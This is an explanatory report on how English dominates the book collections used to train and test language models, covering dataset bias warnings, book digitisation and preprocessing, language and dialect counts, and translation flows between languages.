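# English-language dominance in book collections and its effects on language models and book summarisation

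## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A book corpus is a large collection of books in a form that computers can process. Companies and universities use book corpora to train language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and researchers use them to test how well these models summarise long works. A large share of these collections is in English, and some of the books in other languages are translations from English. People who build the collections have warned that this may produce cultural bias, meaning content, values or accuracy that systematically favour some cultures over others.

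*Echoes from Alexandria* (Scirè, Conia and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the warning, in a few sentences in its limitations section. The paper released a summarisation dataset, a set of texts paired with summaries for training or testing systems that summarise. This one pairs old books in five languages with summaries drawn mostly from Wikipedia. According to the paper, most of the books are in English and many of the translations are from English. The dataset may therefore reflect the values of English literature, and summaries of literature from elsewhere may not be fully accurate, because "every region has had its own historical development". The paper adds that language models can pick up biases from their training data and from the tools that prepare it. This is inherited bias, which a system takes over from a pretrained model or tool it is built on.

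Nearly all of this claim is conditional. Scirè and colleagues compared models and genres, but they did not experimentally compare summaries of English literature with summaries of other literatures. The premise that English dominates also needs slight qualification. English accounts for 1,828 of the 3,383 entries in the part of their dataset with very short summaries, but for just under half (2,375 of 5,001) in the part with full plot summaries.

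A year earlier, Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2022) had attached a similar statement to *BOOKSUM*, an English-only dataset. Its books were all written in or translated into English and are more than fifty years old, so they represent the society of that era. The models the team tried carry the biases of their training text, and the team "did not stress test these models" for those biases. They asked users to bear this in mind. The dataset was still in use in 2025, as one of four benchmarks in *NexusSum*, which presents a summarisation system made of several cooperating language models.

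A French text in Echoes may be a translated English novel, so counting texts by language can make the collection look less English than it is. The same count can make BookSum look more English than it is, because an English text there may be a translated Russian novel.

### How a book reaches a model

Developers rarely describe this path in public. One of the more detailed accounts came out of a copyright infringement lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described what the company had done with books in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

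The process starts with digitisation. Anthropic bought millions of print books, many of them used, and its contractors stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size and scanned them. (It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, which were already digital.) Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns each page image into text by identifying its characters, and any mistakes it makes stay in the text. University libraries have used a similar process. Harvard Library began scanning with Google in 2006, and Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) published the text of 983,004 of the resulting volumes in *Institutional Books 1.0*.

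To select books for training, Anthropic's engineers looked through the books and their catalogue data to learn their languages, their subjects and whether their authors were famous. They then copied the subsets they thought best into "data mixes", trained models on them and revised the choice. The company prized "good writing" that "an editor would approve of". That standard may well favour some languages and traditions unintentionally, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic withdrew a spreadsheet it had produced during the case showing the composition of its data mixes.

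Preprocessing is everything that developers do to raw text before training or testing, from scanning to filtering, splitting and tagging. Anthropic removed headers, footers and page numbers, and could delete repeated books. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) built a much longer sequence of steps for the Harvard volumes, described in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*. Their software repairs inconsistent character codes, separates title pages and indexes from the main text, rejoins words split by line breaks, divides the text into sentences and paragraphs, and tags each paragraph with a language. They designed it partly in reaction to pipelines for web pages, which often keep only English. An English-only filter would discard half of the Harvard corpus.

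In the last step before training, a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, the units a model reads. Tokens are often pieces of words, and each has a number. Tokenisers split the same text differently, so their token counts differ. Cargnelutti and colleagues ran the whole Harvard collection through several tokenisers and got 248 billion tokens with the one for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 311 billion with the one for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

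Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers mix the books with websites and other material, and training adjusts the model over trillions of tokens to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples for a task or style. Kryściński and colleagues, for instance, trained three pretrained models for ten more rounds on paragraphs with one-sentence summaries. None of the three could process a whole book at once, so the team used them to summarise every paragraph, ranked the summaries by the model's confidence and joined the highest-ranked ones.

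Researchers usually judge a system's summary by comparing it with a reference summary written by a human. The usual score is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that the two summaries share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. The common "F1" form divides twice the number of shared items by the total number of items in both summaries, so that a summary can't easily score well just by being very long or very short.

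ROUGE cannot catch a hallucination, which is a statement in a model's output that its source text does not support. A person has to know the book to do that. Kryściński and colleagues hired judges to rate summaries for factuality, but only for single paragraphs, because nobody could be expected to read a whole novel for each rating. Scirè and colleagues kept to fairy tales and short stories for the same reason, with one expert English speaker as the judge. The accuracy half of the warning concerns full-length books from other cultures, which are close to the hardest case for either method.

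### Four links in the chain

As written, the warning is one worry. It is easier to test as four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. **Collections.** Book corpora hold a disproportionate amount of English literature.
2. **Tools.** The software that prepares the text tilts it further towards English.
3. **Absorption.** Models trained on the result take on its lean.
4. **Outputs.** What the models write leans towards the values of English literature, or is less accurate about other literatures.

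Testing the claim about collections requires a unit for counting and a baseline. English's share of the Harvard collection shifts by several points depending on whether one counts tokens, volumes or paragraphs. A library that is half English looks lopsided compared with the world's population, but much less so compared with the shelves of an American university in 1900. "Disproportionate" is meaningless without a baseline, and neither dataset paper gives one.

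One way to test the tools is to run the same software on comparable passages from different languages or literary traditions and count its errors. Another is to compare the make-up of a corpus before and after a filter. It is reasonable to suspect the tools because many of them were built from lopsided data. One program that Cargnelutti and colleagues used to grade OCR quality relies on a language detector that supports 80 languages, but they detected 379 in the collection. A cleanly scanned page in an unsupported language could therefore get a poor grade.

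Lowry-Duda and colleagues score almost every paragraph by having a small language model predict the text token by token and measuring how many bits it needs per byte. Less predictable text scores higher. The highest scores go mostly to OCR gibberish, which makes the measure useful for cleaning, but a good paragraph also scores high if the model saw little of that language in training. A developer who set one cutoff for the whole corpus would discard text in minority languages along with the gibberish, and the next model would also see little of those languages in training. Lowry-Duda and colleagues point out this problem and encourage users to compare each paragraph with others from the same book.

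Absorption is the hardest to establish. If a model recalls *Pride and Prejudice* better than a Tamil classic, that is some evidence about what it was trained on, but remembering a plot is very different from adopting a book's values. The model was also trained on a great many web pages. Good evidence would come from training the same model twice on the same amount of text and changing only the books, but few people can afford to do this at full scale. Some existing models were trained on an unusually restricted range of text. TypewriterLM, which Lowry-Duda and colleagues describe, was trained on English published before 1913 and got 97.7% of its tokens from the Harvard books. A model like that can help to show how a period affects a model, but not how English does, since it has no counterpart in another language.

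Outputs need separate tests for accuracy and values, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. To test accuracy, researchers would want books from several literatures, matched for length and genre. Readers who know each book would check its summary statement by statement. The books should also be about equally famous, since a model trained on many summaries of a classic can write another without relying much on the text. To test values, researchers could compare a model's stories or judgements with those of people from different cultures, or change only a character's name or nationality and see what else in the summary changes.

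Even if book collections are skewed towards English and model outputs show a similar skew, the books may not be the cause. Web text could have produced the same skew, in which case adding ten thousand Bengali novels to the corpus might change very little. Establishing whether the books cause the skew is therefore important for correcting it.

Summarisation datasets are also used for testing, which the chain leaves out. A mostly English dataset used only for testing cannot bias a model, because the model does not learn from it, but it can hide an existing bias. The average score depends mostly on the English books, so a system could do badly on the rest without lowering the average much.

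### Five things that "English" can mean

Calling a book "English" may refer to the language of the copy in the collection or the language in which the author first wrote it. People also use the word for a regional variety (British English as opposed to American or Indian), the period from which most digitised English books come, or the values a book expresses. In many novels these go together closely enough that nobody notices when the meaning changes.

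They do not coincide in Kafka's *Metamorphosis* (1915). Project Gutenberg, a free online library from which both datasets took books, has it in a translation by David Wyllie, and the language field of its record reads "English". Kafka wrote the story in German, but the record has no field for the original language. A careful reader could work it out from the translator's name and the subject class, Germanic literature.

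Library catalogues can identify translations. The language field in the standard catalogue format has separate codes for the language of the text and the language of the original, as well as a flag for translations (Library of Congress, 2026, *041*). The library cooperative OCLC gives the example of an English text translated from Russian, which gets a code for each language. But this information may not carry over into a corpus. Cargnelutti and colleagues took a single language code per volume from Harvard's records and checked it with language-detection software, which can't tell a translation from an original.

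The catalogue doesn't show which regional variety of English a book uses, because it has the same code for all of them, so one has to open the book. In the 2005 Gutenberg release of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, Gregor lies on an "armour-like" back and there is a ring at the door of the "flat", so the English of Wyllie's translation is British. The book also belongs to two periods, since the story is from 1915 but the copyright notice on the translation is from 2002. BookSum's remark about books more than fifty years old would therefore apply to the plot but not to the wording of the translation.

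That leaves a book's values, which catalogues don't record. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, Gregor wakes up as vermin and worries about missing his train. The chief clerk comes to the flat the same morning to accuse him of neglecting his duties, and Gregor, who has another five or six years to go on his parents' debt, begs him to put in a good word at the office. The story could be read as honouring family duty and hard work, or as attacking both. Either way, it is hard to see what would make its values English, but a corpus builder who counts by language still counts the translation as an English book.

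Scirè and colleagues illustrate their dataset with an entry for *Metamorphosis*, whose opening sentence, printed in English, matches Wyllie's translation word for word. Below it are reference summaries in five languages, which differ in what they cover. The English one stops with Gregor struggling to adjust. The German and Spanish ones, which match almost clause for clause, go on to his death, and the French one calls the story a social critique. Differences in a system's scores across these languages therefore partly reflect differences between the references.

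The English reference also calls Gregor a "huge insect", where Wyllie has "horrible vermin". If the reference is shortened to "a salesman wakes up as an insect", a summary faithful to Wyllie's text, "a salesman wakes up as vermin", gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.77, while the incorrect "a salesman wakes up eating an insect" gets 0.86.

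## Counts of languages and varieties in book collections

Of the four claims, the one about collections should be the easiest to test because it only requires counting, although the books are hard to obtain. In every collection that people have managed to count, English is the most common language, making up between about two fifths and all of the text.

The table below covers four book collections. Project Gutenberg, the free library that both summarisation datasets drew on, held nearly 78,000 items in 2026. Its counts by language come from Good Claude Hunting, a website that has no named author and appears to be machine-generated, so they are approximate at best. But they add up to about the right total and put French second, as Project Gutenberg News did in *Project Gutenberg and Languages* (2010).

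BookCorpus is a set of e-books that Google used to train BERT and OpenAI used to train its early GPT models. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) audited it years later. Cargnelutti and colleagues counted the Harvard volumes. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled about two trillion tokens of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text, including books from American and European libraries.

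| Collection | What was counted | Age of the texts | English | Some other languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 76,882 texts in the ten largest languages | Mostly old enough to be out of US copyright | 80.7% | French 5.3%, Finnish 4.6%, German 3.1%, Chinese 0.6% | Good Claude Hunting |
| BookCorpus | 7,185 different e-books | On sale or free online between 2008 and about 2014 | 100%, by design | None | Bandy and Vincent |
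| Harvard's Institutional Books | 1,075,899 catalogue records | At least 60.55% from 1820 to 1920 | 47.11% | German 14.66%, French 12.53%, Chinese 0.57%, Arabic 0.31%, Japanese 0.17% | Cargnelutti and colleagues |
| Common Corpus, parts labelled as books only | 237.8 billion tokens | Out of copyright; before 1884 in several languages | 39% | German 24%, Latin 11%, French 10%, Arabic 0.1% | Langlais and colleagues |

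The percentages for Project Gutenberg and Common Corpus are calculated from the raw counts in those sources. None of the four counts separates originals from translations.

### How the collections got their mix

Project Gutenberg has no policy on which texts to add. Volunteers work on what interests them, which is probably why Finnish is third, with 3,568 texts. That is about 650 texts per million speakers, compared with 25 for German and 0.4 for Chinese. The library had no Finnish texts until November 2003. On an older copy of Project Gutenberg's language list, Esperanto and Tagalog have more than 50 books each, while Arabic, Japanese and Korean, which have larger literatures, have 50 or fewer.

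A corpus made from Project Gutenberg can have a different mix again. *A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language* (2018) offers a uniform copy of more than 50,000 of the books and reports that most earlier studies used either a few hand-picked books or their own method of preparing the text.

BookCorpus is entirely English by design. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT needed novels to match against film dialogue, so they downloaded free English books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. They reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones, of which 2,930 appeared two to five times. A folder for vampire books held 600 files. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of everything listed on Smashwords in 2021.

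A few prolific writers probably supplied much of the text in BookCorpus. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the top 10% of authors wrote 59% of the words. Bandy and Vincent estimated that BookCorpus had about 3,490 authors, but they seem to have swapped two digits and entered 7,815 books instead of 7,185. Using the correct figure of 7,185 gives about 3,210 authors.

They also looked at religion, which is closer to the cultural question. Smashwords as a whole listed about twice as many books on Christianity as on Islam (2,671 and 1,305). BookCorpusOpen, a later imitation of BookCorpus from the same site, had more books on Islam than on Christianity (229 and 154). The labels give a book's subject, not its viewpoint, so a book about Islam could be by an atheist. Still, the two samples of English e-books from one website differ in which religion has more books, and a count by language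 would not show that difference.

BookCorpus's makers published six summary statistics and later took the files down. Bandy and Vincent could audit the collection only because a security hole on the makers' website still let them download it. Books3, which developers also used for many models, was removed after a copyright takedown notice, so it is now hard for outsiders to count. The gap is bigger for the shadow libraries, the sites that supplied Anthropic's millions of pirated copies, because the company withdrew its spreadsheet on the data mixes.

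Common Corpus is open, but its labels make the books hard to count. Some of its parts mix books with newspapers, including the largest English part containing books, at 174.2 billion tokens. Counting all the mixed parts as well raises the English share from 39% to 53%. The German part is labelled "books", but its description mentions a corpus of historical newspapers and magazines. Chinese and Japanese have no separate parts, and a major reason is probably that Langlais and colleagues took cultural texts only from institutions in the US or the EU.

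Because of copyright law, the age of the books also differs by language. The team accepted books by American authors 95 years after publication, so an American novel from the 1920s can qualify. For several European languages, including Spanish and Dutch, they kept only titles from before 1884. The Spanish text used to train a model on these books would therefore be at least 40 years older than some of the English text. If the model then wrote about Spanish families in an old-fashioned way, the cause could be the age of the books rather than their language.

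The Harvard figures are the most careful of the four, but even they vary with the counting method. English accounts for 47.11% of all catalogue records, including 72,673 with no language recorded, and 50.5% when those are excluded. By tokens, its share is 43.83%, while German rises to 17.30% and Chinese to 0.82%. The token counts rely on language-detection software that makes clear errors. It reported 652 million tokens of Interlingua, an invented language from 1951, and 537 million of Mozarabic, a medieval Romance language with few surviving texts. Most of that must be text in other languages, and the figure of 379 languages in the collection is probably too high.

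Harvard's collection has many books in languages other than English, but nearly all of them are in European languages. Icelandic has 2,340 volumes and Japanese 1,850. Hindi and Bengali are not among the thirty largest entries in the catalogue count, the smallest of which is Serbian, with 848 volumes.

### Books per speaker

One way to measure imbalance from these counts is to divide a language's share of the books by its share of the world's speakers. A result of 1 means the two shares are equal.

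In round figures, 1.5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people (18.3%) speak English as a first or second language, and 1.3 billion (15.9%) speak some form of Chinese.

- English: 47.11 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 2.6
- Chinese: 0.57 ÷ 15.9 ≈ 0.036

By this measure, English has about 70 times as many Harvard volumes per speaker as Chinese. The gap is larger if only native speakers are counted, because English has about 400 million of them, which raises its ratio to nearly 10.

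The 70 does not measure anyone's bias, because other factors also affected which books are in the collection. Harvard bought books for American students and scholars, and the collection includes only the volumes that Google scanned. Copyright keeps out most recent books, including nearly everything from China's modern publishing industry. In the 19th century most people in China could not read, which reduced the demand for books. But China had been printing books for centuries before Europe, so a lack of books to buy does not explain the shortage of Chinese volumes.

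The ratio also uses present-day speaker numbers, although most of the dated volumes are from 1820 to 1920, when English had far fewer speakers. Using speaker numbers from that period would make the English ratio higher. The number of speakers is the right baseline for judging whom a model will serve well, but judging whether Harvard's collection misrepresents what the world had published would require the number of books published in each language, which could give a quite different answer.

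### American English

A language count groups all varieties of English together. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares American and British English in training text, tokenisers and model output.

They started with 1,813 pairs of words, 1,538 of which differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and 275 in vocabulary (*elevator* and *lift*). For each pair, they counted both forms in a corpus and divided the American count by the total. If *color* appears 900 times and *colour* 100 times, the pair's score is 90% American. They then combined the scores for the whole corpus, separately for spelling and vocabulary.

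Counting word forms is simple and easy to check, but it ignores meaning. The word *flat* can count as British even when it describes a surface, and *fall* can count as American even when it refers to a fall down the stairs. Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair *mail* and *post* from one dataset because *post* usually meant an online post. Spelling has fewer problems of this kind, though some British publishers have always written *organize* with a z, which the list treats as American.

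Their other method, DiAlign, also picks up grammar and phrasing, such as "at the weekend". It works on short runs of words:

1. Take every run of two to five words in a text, and drop those that contain names or consist only of very common words.
2. Look up how frequent each run is in American and in British books in Google's Ngram database, from 1950 to 2022.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, so that a run twice as common in American books gets 1 and a run twice as common in British books gets −1.
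4. Multiply by a weight, which is the difference between the frequencies divided by their sum. Runs that contain a word from the list of pairs get a further factor of 1.5.
5. Add up the American and British evidence separately, and divide the American total by the sum of both.

Suppose a text has only two informative runs. The first contains *color* and is twice as common in American books, so it scores 1 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 for American. The second has no listed word and is four times as common in British books, so it scores 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 for British. The American share is 0.5 ÷ 1.7, or 29%, so DiAlign classifies the text as British.

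DiAlign chose the right country for 93.18% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in the outlets' topics and house styles rather than in dialect.

All six training corpora leaned towards American English, BookCorpus most strongly. In BookCorpus, 86.81% of spellings and 75.00% of vocabulary were American. In the other five corpora (Wikipedia, two web collections and two mixtures), American spellings ranged from 72.94% in Wikipedia to 77.34%. BookCorpus also ranked first on DiAlign, at 79.90%, while the others were between 72% and 75%.

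The spelling figure is the more reliable of the two. Nayeem and Rafiei list 74 million "documents" in BookCorpus, but these are almost certainly sentences, because the corpus has 74,004,228 sentences and only about 11,000 books. They ran DiAlign on 10,000 documents from each corpus, which for BookCorpus would mean 10,000 sentences averaging 13 words, about half the length of the BBC passages in the accuracy test.

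BookCorpus is also too narrow a sample to show that books are more American than the web. It is one collection of recent e-books from an American website, with a lot of romance and thousands of duplicate files. Harvard's Victorian volumes could well score differently.

The lean towards American English continues in post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76.17% of the 28.9 million matching words were American, and the share was at least 65% in every dataset.

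Nayeem and Rafiei ran both halves of each pair through nine tokenisers and counted the tokens per word. GPT-4o's tokeniser averaged 2.65 tokens for the American spellings and 2.77 for the British ones, a gap of 4.53%. For vocabulary the gap was 16.29%. When the same text needs more tokens, it takes more computation to process and uses more of the model's limited input. Part of the spelling gap may be due to length, since *colour* and *programme* have extra letters. Only the tokeniser of Velvet, an Italian model, used very slightly fewer tokens for the British spellings, and that difference could be chance.

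StableLM 2, from a British developer, clearly inherited its American bias, which no one had to choose. Its tokeniser reuses GPT-4's vocabulary, so it splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

The next experiment measured how well models predict each form. The researchers put the words into plain sentences such as "The word is colour" and calculated the average loss per token, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. They kept only spelling pairs where both sentences had the same number of tokens, so that the tokeniser's splitting could not explain the result. All ten models they tested, a base and a post-trained version from each of five families, had a higher loss on the British sentences.

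The gap for the base version of Llama was 0.189 per token. Over a six-token sentence, this adds up to 1.13, which makes the American version about three times as likely (assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice). In all five model families, the post-trained version had a larger gap than the base version. StableLM's gap nearly doubled, from 0.210 to 0.400. The base and post-trained versions differ in many ways, so these results don't establish which part of post-training was responsible for the increase.

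Every model favoured the American form in 100.0% of the pairs. This uniformity is surprising because the full list includes pairs like *esthetic* and *aesthetic*, where many Americans use the supposedly British form. The researchers may have excluded such pairs by requiring equal token counts. The sentences also contain no clues about where the writer comes from. A British novel would contain many, so the gap might shrink or reverse after a few pages.

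Finally, ten models answered 300 search questions and 300 questions from Reddit in about 50 words each. The researchers had removed any question that contained a word from the list. When the prompt asked for "English", DiAlign classed between 66% and 79% of the answers as American, depending on the model and the type of question. When it asked for "British English", the American share fell from 79.00% to 45.33% for GPT-4o on the search questions, and from 69.00% to 30.00% for Llama 3.3 on the Reddit ones. For StableLM 2, which comes from Britain, the share on the search questions fell only from 74.00% to 69.67%. GPT-4o and the other large models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may follow the instruction better.

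The study is useful here because it finds the same bias towards American English in the data, the tokeniser and the output. It does not establish that the data caused the bias in the other two. Nayeem and Rafiei say that would require retraining a model on rebalanced text or with a different tokeniser. Their comparison also leaves out Indian and Nigerian English, and a preference for the spelling *color* is very weak evidence of whose values a model has absorbed.

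### Share and influence

The share of English in a book collection measures the text available for training, which differs from the text that influenced the model. Developers can repeat a good source several times during training and sample a poor one lightly. They can also remove duplicates, which would shrink BookCorpus by about a third. Models also learn about famous novels from reviews, study guides and quotations on the web, which a count of books leaves out.

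Books are also a small part of language models' training data. Langlais and colleagues put the training data of recent openly documented models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3, at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. The Harvard release, at 242 billion tokens, would be between 0.7% and 1.7% of that, and BookCorpus, at 1.28 billion, would be under 0.01%.

The rest of a model's training data can have a much higher share of English than the books do. Nayeem and Rafiei cite figures of about 92.65% English for GPT-3 and 89.7% for Llama 2. Adding the Harvard volumes to a similar mix would lower the English share. Considering language alone, a large research library would therefore help reduce English dominance, even if half of it is in English and hardly any of it is in Hindi.

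Books could still influence what models write more than their share of the training data suggests. Langlais and colleagues note that creative writing is scarce in web-based training data, while over 30% of requests in one collection of a million ChatGPT conversations involved stories, role-play or other creative work. If most of a model's long fiction comes from books, a book collection dominated by English might affect its stories far more than its answers to factual questions. Estimating this effect would require knowing which books a developer holds and how heavily it weights them, and developers rarely publish either. The counts above cover collections that outsiders could access, and the largest commercial models may have learned from quite different books.

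## Records of which books get translated

Language counts do not separate translations from originals, so a collection in many languages can contain many more books first written in English than it appears to. Norwegian libraries, for example, hold Norwegian translations of Agatha Christie alongside Ibsen.

Many books in other languages are translations from English, so these translations matter for multilingual collections such as Common Corpus. Far fewer books are translated into English, but in an English-only dataset such as BookSum, these translations are the only examples of literature from other languages.

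### Translations from English

The widest record of translated books is the Index Translationum, a bibliography that the League of Nations started in the early 1930s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, later took over. National agencies sent lists of the translations published in their countries. The electronic records begin with 1979. By 2007 they numbered about 1.7 million and came from some 130 countries, according to UN News' *UNESCO marks anniversary of translation index* (2007). The total later passed two million.

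English is the original language of 1,266,110 of these translations, or 62% of those from the ten most common source languages. Its share of all translations rose from 43% in 1979 to more than 60% in 2002.

| Language | Translations out of it | Translations into it | Out for every one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,266,110 | 164,509 | 7.7 |
| French | 226,123 | 240,045 | 0.94 |
| German | 208,240 | 301,935 | 0.69 |
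| Russian | 103,624 | 100,806 | 1.03 |
| Spanish | 54,588 | 228,559 | 0.24 |
| Japanese | 29,246 | 130,649 | 0.22 |

Chinese is not among the ten most common source languages for translated books; Latin is tenth. Language on the Move found Chinese in 16th place in an earlier version of the figures.

Six of the ten most translated authors in the Index wrote in English: Christie, Shakespeare, Enid Blyton, Barbara Cartland, Danielle Steel and Stephen King. Shakespeare's works have 4,296 translations, and Cartland's romances have 3,652. If translations spread the values of English literature, they do so in large part through crime, romance and children's books.

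These counts treat each edition as a separate entry. Translation Patterns, a newsletter by the researchers Király and Kiséry, gives the example of Kafka's *Amerika*, where five English-language editions of three translations would make five entries. A book with a print run of 100 also counts as much as a bestseller with 100,000. This is a serious flaw for studying what people read, but it matters less here because a corpus built from library shelves also includes each edition regardless of how many copies it sold.

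The Index is of no use for recent years. Király and Kiséry found that UNESCO had processed 2011 data for only two countries, Monaco and Qatar. The last year processed was 2009 for 29 countries and earlier for about half of all countries. Some agencies kept sending lists, but nobody seems to have added them to the Index.

The electronic records also start too late to cover the older collections. Most of the dated Harvard volumes are from 1820 to 1920, when the share of translations from English may have been quite different.

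*Books in Translation*, an April 2026 report by Miha Kovač, Rüdiger Wischenbart and two colleagues, gives newer figures for Europe, based on data from national libraries and the book trade. It found that English was the original language of 50% to 70% of translated titles across most of the continent, according to Publishers Weekly. An EU expert group had earlier put the share at about 54%, a figure quoted in Dansk PEN's *Translators on the cover* (2022). The English share is growing, according to Rüdiger Wischenbart Content and Consulting's *The ThinkPub Report "Books in Translation"* (2026), which attributes the growth to market power and the rising cost of translation rights.

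Kovač and colleagues also found that translations typically make up 20% to 40% of new books in markets with fewer than 10 million speakers, and 12% to 15% in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Multiplying these ranges by the English share gives a rough idea of how English a collection could be without containing any text in English:

- Small markets: between 20% × 50% = 10% and 40% × 70% = 28% of new titles
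- Large markets: between 12% × 50% = 6% and 15% × 70% = 10.5% of new titles

In a collection that sampled new books evenly, books of English origin would therefore be a minority, though they could be a large minority in a small language. Their share of the words may be higher than their share of the titles. In France, 19.9% of translated titles in 2024 came from Japanese, largely because of manga, which contains little text for a model to learn from.

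### Centre and periphery

*Translation as Epistemic Infrastructure* (ECSPM, 2026) summarises the sociologist Johan Heilbron's 1999 model of translation as a world system with a centre and a periphery. A language's position depends on how many of the world's translations come from it, not on how many people speak it. English is "hypercentral", the source of about 60% of translations. German and French are central, with around 10% each. Russian, Spanish, Italian and Swedish are semi-central, with 1% to 3% each, and all other languages, including Chinese and Arabic, are peripheral.

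Books move between peripheral languages mainly through the centre. Direct translations between Slovenian and Bulgarian, for example, are "almost non-existent", and translators often work from an English version instead. A Slovenian novel in Bulgarian can therefore contain choices made by the translator into English. English-language publishers also influence which books get translated, because a book that has come out in English is more likely to appear in other languages.

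Kovač and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate a Slovenian poem into English, both directly and through Zulu. The direct translation was adequate, but going through Zulu produced what they called "a new poem", without the cultural and political subtext. They tested only one poem, with an old model, and chose Zulu because it has almost no contact with Slovenian. Using English as the intermediate language would probably lose less.

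Translations are only 2% to 4% of books published in the US and UK, compared with 15% to 18% in France and about 25% in Italy and Spain, according to reports from 1985 to 1992. The translation scholar Anthony Pym accepts these figures but argues that a language with a great many books of its own will have a low percentage of translations. He therefore disputes the common view that the figures show English-speaking culture is closed to the rest of the world.

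Suppose publishers bring out 100,000 new books a year in English and 10,000 in another language, and publishers in each language translate 5% of the other's books. The smaller language then has 5,000 translations, a third of its 15,000 titles, while English has 500, or 0.5% of its titles. English is the source of 91% of the translations, even though both groups of publishers are equally open to translating.

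The size of a language's publishing industry can't be the whole explanation, since China's is one of the largest in the world and Chinese is still far down the list. More importantly for a corpus, Pym's argument concerns what can be inferred from the imbalance about a culture's attitudes. Whether or not anyone was closed-minded, a model trained on the smaller language's books would learn from a collection one-third of which was translated from English.

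The system has also not always had one centre. Anatoly Shaikevich's analysis of the Index for 1955 to 1983 points to several clusters of languages that changed over time, according to Translation Patterns. Lenin is still the seventh most translated author in the database. A corpus of Czech or Polish books from those decades might well include a large share of translations from Russian.

### Translations into English

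Translations made up about 3% of books published in the UK and Ireland over two decades, according to a study by the organisation Literature Across Frontiers, covered in Brave New Words (2015). The share was somewhat higher for literature, peaking at 5.23% in 2011.

British readers bought 3.8 million copies of translated fiction in 2025, up from 2.9 million in 2016, according to the Booker Prize Foundation. The most popular original languages changed from Swedish, French and Italian to Japanese, French and Russian. The Irish Times' *Gains in translation for fiction readers and publishers* (2022) put translated fiction at 5.63% of UK and Irish sales in 2021.

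Sales figures overstate how much translated fiction would be in a corpus with one copy of each title. In the UK, translations made up 1.5% of fiction titles but 5% of fiction sales in 2015, according to a study by the market research firm Nielsen that Adweek covered.

For the US, the best source is the Translation Database, which the publisher Chad Post started. It lists some 7,600 works of fiction and poetry for 2008 to 2022, or about 500 a year, as Post reported in Publishers Weekly (2023). The database as a whole covers 84 languages, but French, Spanish and German account for 45% of the titles. The University of Rochester's *Translation Database* explains that it includes only books that are new to American readers, so these figures leave out reprints and new translations of classics. Post enters the books by hand, and in *Every Translation Database Post Hides a Listicle* he wrote that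 he had not really updated the database for over two years after August 2023, so the newest American figures are incomplete.

Books translated into English are not a representative sample of other literatures. Men wrote 74% of the translated fiction and poetry published in the US in 2008 and 52% in 2022. Independent and non-profit presses, university presses and Amazon's translation imprint together published almost five times as many titles as the five biggest publishing groups, among the 60 most active publishers of translations. Translations into and out of English may therefore differ in the kinds of books chosen as well as in number. Other countries get many English-language bestsellers, while American readers get a smaller selection that depends heavily on what small presses choose to publish.

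None of these counts describes the translations in BookSum, whose books are all more than fifty years old.

### The Norwegian collection

Norway offers a rare count of originals and translations in a collection that researchers used to train language models. Publishers there must deposit their books with the National Library, which has digitised almost everything in Norwegian. The Mímir project used these holdings to test what copyrighted text adds to a language model. For this test, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) separated the copyrighted books written in Norwegian from the translations.

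| | Books | Words | Average words per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in Norwegian | 392,887 | 13.35 billion | 33,985 |
| Translated | 96,258 | 4.70 billion | 48,784 |
| Translations as a share of both | 19.7% | 26.0% | |

Translations are about a fifth of the books but 26% of the words, because the average translation is 44% longer than the average original. One possible reason is that the originals include more short works, such as pamphlets and local reports, which nobody would pay to translate. The share of words is more relevant to language models because they learn from words.

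De la Rosa and colleagues do not report how many of the translations were from English, although most of the books had their original language on record. If the 50% to 70% share from the European report also held here, books translated from English would make up 13% to 18% of the words. That is only a guess, because the report did not draw on Norwegian data and the library's books go back much further. Older translations into Norwegian may well have come more often from Swedish, Danish or German.

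### What translation changes in a text

A translated book keeps its plot and characters, but its wording is entirely new. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and scholar Lawrence Venuti argued that British and American publishers and reviewers want translations that read as if the author had written in English. Translators therefore replace unfamiliar expressions with familiar ones, so readers don't notice the translator's decisions or how foreign the original was. Király and Kiséry find it embarrassing that people still cite the book's translation statistics, but Venuti's argument about style does not depend on them.

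Office workers in a Japanese novel might address each other by surname with the suffix *-san*, and the translator might use first names because they sound more natural in English. A model trained on the translation would get false evidence about how formal Japanese offices are, even though the catalogue would correctly list the book as Japanese literature.

Gideon Toury suggested two laws of translation. The first, interference, is that features of the source language carry over into the translation. The second, growing standardisation, is that translators tend to replace unusual wording with more conventional wording. Researchers can look for both effects by comparing translations with books originally written in the same language, for instance by measuring sentence length, variety of vocabulary or the frequency of constructions typical of the source language.

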